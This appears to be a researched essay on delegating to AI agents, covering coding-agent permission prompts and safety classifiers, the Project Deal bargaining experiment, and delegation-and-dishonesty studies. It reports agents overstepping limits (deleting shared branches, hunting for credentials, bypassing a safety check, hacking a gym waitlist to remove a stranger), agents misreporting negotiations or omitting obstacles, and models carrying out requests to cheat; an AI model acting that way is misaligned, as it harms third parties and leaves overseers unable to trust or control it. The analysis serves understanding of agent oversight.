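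Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout the session.

People in the industry call this decline approval fatigue. Someone who has approved a long run of harmless requests stops reading them. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor but give no measurements.

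In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove much by itself, because most of the commands are probably safe. Together with the experiment, though, it suggests that people give many of these approvals by reflex.

Many users avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule automatically allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users aren't carefully reviewing commands, so an automated check wouldn't replace careful review.

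Developers reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of its individual actions. This makes sense, because a plan concerns the result the developer wants, and she has fewer plans than actions to read. But the gap is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which a developer also picks if she wants the agent to change fewer files. Many of the 39% may therefore be requests for a better design. Anthropic also didn't plant dangerous plans to test how many developers would notice them.

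A plan also can't list what the agent will do when it meets an unforeseen obstacle. Reviewing plans is a good way to control the direction of the work, but catching the rare dangerous command requires another check.

### When review stops paying

The opening section's rule was to check an action when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of harm, *d* is the chance of catching it, *L* is the loss, and *c* is the cost of checking. In the experiment, *d* was 17% for a fresh reviewer and 5% for one who had already answered 50 prompts.

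The other numbers here are made up. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that a dangerous command costs $3,000 to fix, and that a developer whose time costs $90 an hour takes ten seconds to read a prompt, which costs 25 cents. Early in the session, checking a command prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.17 × $3,000, or 51 cents, which is more than the check costs. After 50 prompts, checking prevents an expected loss of only 15 cents, so it is no longer worth the developer's time.

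| How the command gets checked | Expected cost per command |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks | $3.00 |
| A fresh developer checks | $2.74 |
| A developer checks after 50 prompts | $3.10 |
| The classifier checks | $0.33, plus the cost of running it and of false alarms |

With these numbers, the fresh developer should review commands if a dangerous one would cost more than about $1,500, and the tired developer only if it would cost more than $5,000. Different assumptions would change both thresholds, but the tired developer's would always be 3.4 times the fresh developer's, because 17% is 3.4 times 5%.

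Even when review pays, it doesn't protect much. The fresh developer still lets 83% of the dangerous commands through.

A person who reviews every command on top of the classifier adds very little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of those. At the same prices, those six extra catches justify reading every prompt only if a dangerous command would cost more than about $44,000. This threshold is very rough because it is based on so few catches. Losing a production database could easily cost more than that, which helps explain why Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on.

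That developer would probably also do better than the testers, because she would see few prompts and know that each one mattered. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, so someone who approved only those would see about one prompt for every 125 actions.

### Evidence from the company that sells the product

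Anthropic published the August figures to justify a change to its own product, and it helped its case by comparing the classifier with typical users clicking through prompts. In its earlier account of auto mode, Anthropic also considered people who review every action carefully, and conceded that for them the switch is "arguably a regression". Both claims can be true because typical and careful users behave so differently.

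In the test behind that earlier account, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in sessions at the company. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Many of the 52 were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so the sample over-represents dangers that people notice. The test therefore can't show whether people or the classifier would be better at catching dangers that people are less likely to notice. False alarms were rare, at 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

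The main weakness of the August experiment is that the testers weren't working on their own code. A tester who approved a command to wipe a disk would lose nothing. In the checking rule, *L* was close to zero for them, so they had little reason to read carefully. A developer with a week of unsaved work on her machine has more reason to. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones can be subtle and harder to catch. The true detection rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier's.

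The fall from 17% to 5% deserves somewhat more doubt. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts, or whether its timing was randomized. Testers who rushed through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with. Still, the research on automation bias among weapon crews gives reason to expect some decline.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, but this evidence is weaker. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model then graded the sessions for harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

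The flagging is a bigger problem. Suppose auto mode and manual mode each had 1,000 sessions, with serious harm in ten. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions would contain serious harm. These match the reported shares, even though the two modes would be equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report what fraction of sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

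Two outside firms also tested auto mode, by arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result is reassuring about the product but is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks switched off.

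Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These numbers show that the check doesn't annoy people much, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses. Cursor was also launching a product at the time.

The claim that routine approval catches few dangerous commands looks well supported because the gap in the experiment is large. The claim that auto mode reduces harm in real use is plausible, but the published data don't establish it.

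### Doing the task well and staying within scope

A coding agent that programs well can still issue dangerous commands. Anthropic describes several cases adapted from its internal log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server, though she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials it could use. A third failed a safety check while deploying software and tried again with an option that skips the check.

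All three agents were solving their problems competently, but they exceeded their authorised scope, which is a failure of integrity rather than ability. A developer who has watched an agent finish 300 tasks has learned a lot about the quality of its work, but much less about what it does when an access restriction blocks it from finishing, because most of those tasks may never have involved one.

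The classifier also makes errors on the same distinction. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it would treat a request to tidy up a set of changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

One of the two qualities can even improve while the other gets worse. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It was also less accurate in reporting what it had done. Yet according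 to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to giving up early. Jain said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

Persistence helps an agent get past a bug, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a rule, and the agent can't always tell the difference. Anthropic faces a similar trade-off. In its February study, it praised Claude for stopping to ask questions, which Claude did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But according to the current documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

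An agent that stays within its authorised scope in one test may still exceed it in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model before GPT-6.1, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra leaving its stated scope in some simulated security exercises, again without the usual safeguards. Sometimes it did so after explicit instructions about what was off limits. An observed failure rate of zero also means little without the number of trials. By the 3/*n* bound, 100 runs without a failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

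OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The new model's safety document, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the model with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved version. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work.

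This matters most to the experienced users in the February study. A developer who approves each command has a chance to see what the agent is doing. One who lets it run and then looks at the result depends partly on the agent's own report. If the report leaves out the failed safety check, she may not know there is anything to investigate, and she won't learn of the failure from finished work that runs correctly.

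A developer can ask the agent to be careful. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions that tell the model to proceed on reversible assumptions but check with the user before doing anything irreversible or destructive. These are sensible, but they rely on the agent to recognise such an action and stop. It is safer to keep the passwords for the live database off the machine where the agent works, as OpenAI did with the internet connection. An agent that looks for other credentials then won't find any there, even if no one is still reading the approval prompts.

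## Project Deal: agents that bargained for their users

A developer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but someone whose agent sells her bicycle can't test the sale price that way, because she doesn't know what price another agent would have got. In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that let its researchers see the two prices.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office traded personal belongings. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into the agent's instructions.

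The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging service. They took turns in random order, and an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. Users could not step in, and the agents did not consult them or ask them to approve deals. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know that the models varied. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and nobody learned which until after a survey. The Haiku deals were simulated, so no one lost money by having a weaker agent.

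### What the stronger model was worth

In the real run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. The comparison between the models relies mainly on the two mixed runs, in which users were randomly assigned a model.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
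| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

(The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were in fact equally good.)

The price differences are small in dollars, but they come to about 12% or 13% of the average sale price, which was only $20.05. The average participant in the real run took part in 5.4 deals, half of them sales. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost someone about $14 over the week, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make.

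The gap was much larger for one broken bicycle. An employee called Rowan had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It posted a request for any kind of bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. Celine's agent offered a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair, for around $75. Rowan's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. Both agents used Opus. When Haiku sold the same bicycle for Celine to the same buyer, it got $38.

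Rowan gained what Celine lost, and price differences in general help one side by as much as they hurt the other. An Opus seller raised the price by $2.68 and an Opus buyer lowered it by $2.45, so two Opus agents would settle within about 25 cents of the price that two Haiku agents would. The better model gets a better price only when the other side has a worse one, so nearly all of this advantage would disappear if everyone upgraded.

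The extra deals are harder to value. They are counted the same way as a purchase by one participant's agent, which bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a more general problem, that agents bargaining for someone tend to prefer agreement even when the terms are bad for that person. The number of deals therefore measures an agent's activity but not its benefit to the user.

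### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model, Haiku, got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

These averages may hide one-sided deals that cancel out. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who sold for too little and bought for too much could have rated one deal 6 and the other 2, for an average of 4. But the satisfaction ratings do not have this problem, and they barely differed either.

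Participants also ranked the four runs after seeing the results of all of them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about a third of the time. But the sample was too small for this to be strong evidence of indifference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%.

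Participants were also ranking bundles of goods rather than prices. Someone whose Haiku agent found her a book she wanted could sensibly prefer that run to one in which Opus saved her $3 on a book she didn't want. So the survey shows that participants' opinions were a poor guide to which model had represented them, but it doesn't show that they would have missed a bad price if someone had pointed it out.

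### Why one price is not enough

A sale price depends on the item, who wants it that week, which agent bids first, and the seller's agent. In one run, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. In another, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. If the owner saw only the $35, she could check that it was above her minimum, but she couldn't tell whether a better agent would have got more or whether few people had wanted a ruby.

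Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much the other factors matter. Across the two mixed runs, Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items once, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average (*p* = 0.011). That *p*-value implies that the price gap had a standard deviation of about $9. If the gaps followed a bell curve, Haiku would have done at least as well as Opus on about one item in three.

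So even an owner who could watch both models sell the same item would draw the wrong conclusion about a third of the time. She would need about 50 of these pairs of sales to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the real run, the average participant sold fewer than three items and sold each one only once.

This makes a poor bargainer harder to detect than a coding agent that deletes files. A user eventually notices missing files, but an agent that loses its user 12% on every sale never does anything she would call a failure. After 300 sales, its record would look perfect to her, and she could trust it far too much even though she had paid attention throughout.

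The problem is Haiku's ability, not its loyalty. Nothing in Project Deal suggests that it favoured the other side, and Anthropic gave the agents no reason to, unlike a shop that pays for the assistant its customers use.

### Stronger and weaker agents in other experiments

Researchers outside Anthropic had already found a similar gap in simulations. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, was the buyer, weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less than a copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When it was the seller, weaker buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than a copy did. In Project Deal, by contrast, the choice of model mattered about equally for buyers and sellers. The weak models in the simulation are now very old,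 so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products.

Some of the failures in that simulation would be obvious to a user. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, which would show up on a bank statement. It would be less obvious to a user that several models paid more than the list price when they had a large budget. This often happened because the models revealed the budget and the seller raised the price to match, although the researchers had told the models not to disclose it unless necessary. Rowan's agent also disclosed its budget when it announced its $100, but the seller still asked for less.

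How well an agent bargains also depends on its opponent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains. Gemini-3-Pro split the gains about evenly with a copy of itself, but took 66.7% of the gains when buying from other companies' models. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% when selling to other companies' models. A user who tested her agent against a copy of itself would see a fair split and learn little about how it would do in a real market.

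An agent can also fail to use a strong bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it was under. The models largely ignored these differences when selling. In three of the four comparisons reported, sellers in strong and weak positions got the same median price. A seller with a second buyer waiting would presumably expect her agent to use that advantage, and she couldn't tell from a reasonable-looking price that it hadn't.

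### Whether instructions helped

Participants in Project Deal could tell their agents how to bargain. One wanted to seem nice because he would be trading with coworkers. Another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.43). The items they sold went for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which was not significant either. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also easily be due to chance.

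The agents did follow instructions about style, and Rowan's played the cowboy throughout. A user who asks her agent to be tough and then reads tough-sounding messages could easily conclude that she has influenced the price. In Project Deal, such instructions probably had little or no effect on prices. But there were only 69 participants, and they chose their own instructions, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

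In another experiment, instructions mattered a great deal. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. The buyer's dealer price was $4,000 above the seller's trade-in offer. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting, and better results earned them bigger bonuses. Their personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while numerical encodings, presumably of the text they wrote, explained 63%. Using better models made "not much of a difference".

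Anthropic acknowledges the tension between these results and its own. The results probably differ because the two experiments tested different things. A few words about tone in a short interview give an agent little guidance, while a playbook can set an opening offer, a schedule of concessions and a walk-away point. The playbooks probably also varied much more in quality than the Project Deal instructions did.

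A competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) supports this reading, since it also had people write full prompts for their agents. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that it included over 180,000 negotiations. Prompts that emphasised warmth did better overall. Those that emphasised dominance won more points when the agents reached a deal, but created less total value for the two sides. So tone can matter, but telling an agent to be aggressive is not obviously a good idea.

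If instructions matter this much, they are a second source of disadvantage that a user can't see. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the skill of writing them "machine fluency" and finds that it varies a lot between people. A user with poor results could have a weak model, a bad prompt or bad luck, and she can't tell which from the price alone.

### How far the result carries

The participants worked for an AI company and volunteered to let its product trade for them, so they were probably more trusting than most people. They were spending money that Anthropic had given them, and half the items sold for $12 or less. Someone selling a $20,000 car would look up what similar cars cost and might notice a 12% loss, which would be $2,400.

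Participants were dealing with colleagues they would meet in person to hand over the goods. This may have made people more inclined to call a deal fair, and it gave nobody much reason to cheat. Anthropic points out that companies would have different incentives and might try to manipulate the agents they trade with.

Sixty-one of the 69 participants started the survey and ranked the runs, but only 52 finished it. If the people who dropped out were the least satisfied, the ratings are too favourable. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has more to gain from finding that the stronger one gets better prices than from finding that customers can't tell the difference.

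The price effects look fairly solid, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and compared the same items across runs. The estimates leave out items that never sold, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The evidence that people don't notice is much weaker, but the claim is plausible because the difference would be hard to detect from a single price.

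### Feedback that would reveal a poor bargain

The obvious source of feedback is the agent, which could consult its user and report on the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 simulated negotiations. Agents that could consult a simulated user earned 13.7% more than agents that, like those in Project Deal, worked from a written description. A conversation at the start produced about half of the gain, and there was no gain when the user only ever replied "I'll leave it to you".

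But in about 13% of negotiations with a user, the agent misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative, for example by telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48. The rate was 46% for Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model did the labelling and the users were simulated. Misreporting was unrelated to the agent's payout, so a good price is not evidence of an honest report. A user who wants to know what happened should read the messages between the agents rather than the summary.

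Users' own preferences are not much help either. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In each of three games they could use a different kind of AI help: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on theirs, or a delegate that acted for them. People mostly preferred to keep control. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise the group's total gains, and that effect was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing all three kinds of help.

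A more useful measure is how the gains from a deal were divided. Suppose Celine would have accepted $30 for her bicycle and Rowan would have paid $80, leaving a gain of $50 to divide. She gets 70% of the gain at a price of $65, but only 16% at $38. A price of $38 looks acceptable next to her $30 minimum, but poor next to the $80 he would have paid. Researchers can calculate these shares because they set both limits. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) similarly compares agents with the best result they could have reached while staying faithful to their user's instructions.

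In a real market, nobody knows both the buyer's and the seller's limits. After a deal, a marketplace could ask each side for its limit in confidence and tell both how they did, though people would have little reason to answer truthfully if they expected to trade again. The marketplace could also check what agents claim. *BazaarBench* (2026) does this in a simulated market by comparing claims with records of each item's owner and condition. Such checks also matter to the people on the other side, since an agent may mislead them to get its user a better price.

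For ordinary goods, a user can compare the price with recent sales of similar items, or get a quote from a second agent before accepting. Neither check works well for an unusual item such as a broken folding bicycle. The most reliable evidence would come from pooling many people's deals. Anthropic needed most of its 782 transactions to detect a difference of about $2.50. A large marketplace could publish the average prices that different models get for comparable items. It would have to assign some of the models at random, as Anthropic did, because people who pay for a stronger agent may also own better goods.

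## Agents that treat other people unfairly for their user's benefit

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that an AI agent had removed a stranger from a gym waiting list to help its user, Andrew. He works for a company that sells AI products and was trying out OpenClaw, the agent that the students in the opening section used, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, he asked for a place in a popular morning class, and the agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It exploited a flaw in the booking software and removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

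Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. It apologised and promised not to touch anyone else's place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that the other member could only rejoin at the back of the list, behind Andrew, and that nobody seems to have told them what happened.

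The agent was loyal in a narrow sense, because it helped only Andrew. It was also fairly able, although it gained him only one place and acted before checking whether it could reverse the change. Its main failure was of integrity, because it exceeded its authorised scope and treated another customer unfairly. It was honest with Andrew, though. If it had reported only that he was now third, he would probably have assumed that someone had dropped out.

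It is doubtful that the agent served even Andrew, its user, well. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot* reports that he was alarmed, and he presumably cared more about staying on good terms with his gym than about moving up one place. The agent pursued the goal he had typed at the expense of his other interests.

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) asks whether Andrew was supposed to specify a booking "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". His request left the method open. A waiting list moves only when someone leaves it, so the agent had few honest ways to get him to the top, apart from asking the gym. Andrew may not have thought about this, because he didn't have to choose a method. Several experiments have tested whether people behave better or worse when they act through an agent, and the answer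 seems to depend on how specific their instructions have to be.

### Deciding in advance

Research on human go-betweens suggested that people would behave worse when acting through an agent. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, cite work finding that customers are less angry when a drug company raises prices through an intermediary than when it raises them itself. They ran four experiments on an online platform to test whether computer agents have a similar effect.

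The first three used the ultimatum game. One player receives 20 tickets for a $30 lottery and offers some to the other, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants also played the impunity game, in which a second player who rejects the offer gets nothing but the first player still keeps their own share. Some people played directly, while others told an agent in advance what to do, and it followed those instructions exactly. The other player was always a computer script, although participants believed it was a person or an agent acting for one.

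| What the experiment measured | Participants | Playing directly | Through an agent | *p*-value | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets offered, out of 20 | 197 | 6.39 | 7.22 | 0.043 | 2% |
| Acceptance of an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 198 | 62% | 39% | below 0.001 | 9% |
| The same, in a repeat | 300 | 60% | 45% | 0.018 | 3% |
| Agreement with a tough buyer | 96 | 44% | 23% | 0.036 | 5% |

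(The last column gives roughly how much of the remaining variation between people the way of playing explains, so these are small to moderate effects.)

In the fourth experiment, participants sold mobile phones to a buyer whose offers never rose above about a fifth of the best possible score. They trained their agents by deciding how to answer 21 example offers. They lowered their demands by an average of 80 points out of 760 when negotiating through agents, compared with 266 when negotiating directly. This toughness hurt the sellers, because those who reached no deal got no lottery tickets.

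De Melo and colleagues think the cause is having to decide in advance. Someone playing directly who is offered two tickets just chooses between two and none, while someone instructing an agent has to consider every offer from 0 to 20 and decide where to start accepting. She needs a rule that works for all of them, so she uses the ordinary norm of fairness.

They tested this in the third experiment by adding a group who answered every possible offer in advance but had no agent. This group accepted 46% of the unfair offers, almost the same as the people with agents. *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2017) reports a separate experiment with 145 people, in which some participants instructed another person instead of an agent. Those participants accepted 38%, compared with 37% for those who programmed an agent and 53% for those who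 played directly, so the effect doesn't depend on using a machine. The explanation fits the first experiment less well, because a player who makes an offer chooses only one number, with or without an agent.

"Fairer" here includes rejecting an unfair offer, which behavioural economists count as fair. Three of the four experiments therefore measured whether people would put up with unfair treatment of themselves. Only the first measured generosity to someone else, and its result was the weakest, at less than one extra ticket out of 20.

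According to de Melo and colleagues, earlier work by Grosz and colleagues found that people's agents were more demanding than the people themselves in a negotiation game, and Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that programming an agent moved people's decisions closer to what game theory calls rational. The fourth experiment can't separate fairness from greed, since a fair seller and a greedy one would both have refused that buyer's offers. Greed is a poor explanation for the results of the second and third, because nobody in those games could get a better offer by refusing.

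Self-driving cars provide a better test of generosity. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) studied dilemmas in which a choice that benefits the driver, such as greater comfort, hurts everyone, for example by harming the environment. The computerised experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). People cooperated more when they programmed their cars in advance than when they drove, apparently because they focused less on the immediate selfish reward. Gratch says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected the opposite.

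In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues had people contribute to a common fund to avert a shared loss. Groups cooperated more, and averted the loss more often, when their members delegated to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

Even so, widespread use of agents might not make offers more generous. In de Melo and colleagues' first experiment, participants offered 7.27 tickets to a person but only 6.34 to an agent acting for a person. This drop was about as large as the increase in offers when participants programmed an agent to act for them. If both sides used agents, offers might be roughly the same as if neither did.

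### Leaving the method to the machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a simple program. In the second, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and their results were nearly the same as in the first study.

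| How people made the reports | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Type in each roll | 95% |
| By writing rules | State what to report for each number | 75% |
| By supplying examples | Pick one of three sets of sample reports to train the program | 50% |
| By setting a goal | Turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the decline to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" knows that it is a lie, but turning a dial towards profit gets them the same money without writing the lie down.

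The 15% figure somewhat overstates how dishonest people were. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the reported rolls, which doesn't depend on these categories, and the main results held, as they did with different labels on the dial.

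The same thing can happen in ordinary business. Köbis and colleagues mention that US regulators sanctioned the seller of a tool for writing customer reviews. The tool turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims, so users didn't have to invent the details themselves.

### How people and machines respond to a request to cheat

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for an AI model. The participants judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate for written rules. Outside readers put the share at 40%. Participants did not ask the AI model to cheat significantly more than they asked the human agent to.

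The AI agents carried out requests to cheat more often than the human agents did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as human agents and paid them extra for reporting what their principal wanted. Even so, these people carried out only about 40% of the requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

The fourth study used a tax task instead of a dice task. People earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and machine agents 61% of the time.

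The human agents were no more likely than the machines to be completely honest about taxes, which complicates the idea that people refuse and machines obey. Both declared the full income in 35% of these cases. The human agents declared part of the income in another 39%, while the machines did so in only 4%. The people in this study were mainly more willing to compromise. Declaring part of the income is still dishonest, but the charity loses less money than if none is declared.

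Reminding the models to be honest helped only a little unless the reminder was blunt. Köbis and colleagues tried a general statement about fairness, a statement that misreporting dice is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each one either in a company's standing instructions to the model or at the end of the user's request. In the dice task, the three newer models still usually cheated unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's request. A safeguard is awkward to place there because a user who wants to cheat won't add it.

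All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The gym case suggests that the underlying problem hasn't gone away, though it differs in that Andrew never asked for anyone to be removed. A model that refuses every explicit request to cheat could still choose an unfair method by itself.

### Why delegation made people fairer in one set of experiments and less honest in the other

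The two sets of experiments gave people different kinds of control. De Melo and colleagues' agents had almost no discretion, so the person chose the offer, or the answer to each offer, and had to take responsibility for the result. With the dial, the person stated a goal and the program found a way to meet it, so the person could avoid thinking about the lies this required.

When people set up a program to act for them, how much they decide for themselves may matter more than the technique they use. De Melo and colleagues and Köbis and colleagues both had people train a program with examples. De Melo's sellers answered each example themselves and became harder to pressure. Köbis's participants chose among ready-made sets, each of which listed ten die rolls but showed only five of the reports, and half chose a dishonest set.

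That explanation is incomplete, because writing rules for dice rolls is as explicit as answering a list of offers, yet it lowered honesty from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. One possible reason is that people who reported their own rolls were already so honest that planning ahead could hardly make them more so. Another is that cheating on the dice visibly harmed only the researchers' budget, while the ultimatum game had another player. A third is that a person who writes six rules has to lie only once to cheat on ten rolls. These explanations remain guesses because nobody has tested the same people on the same task under both kinds of control.

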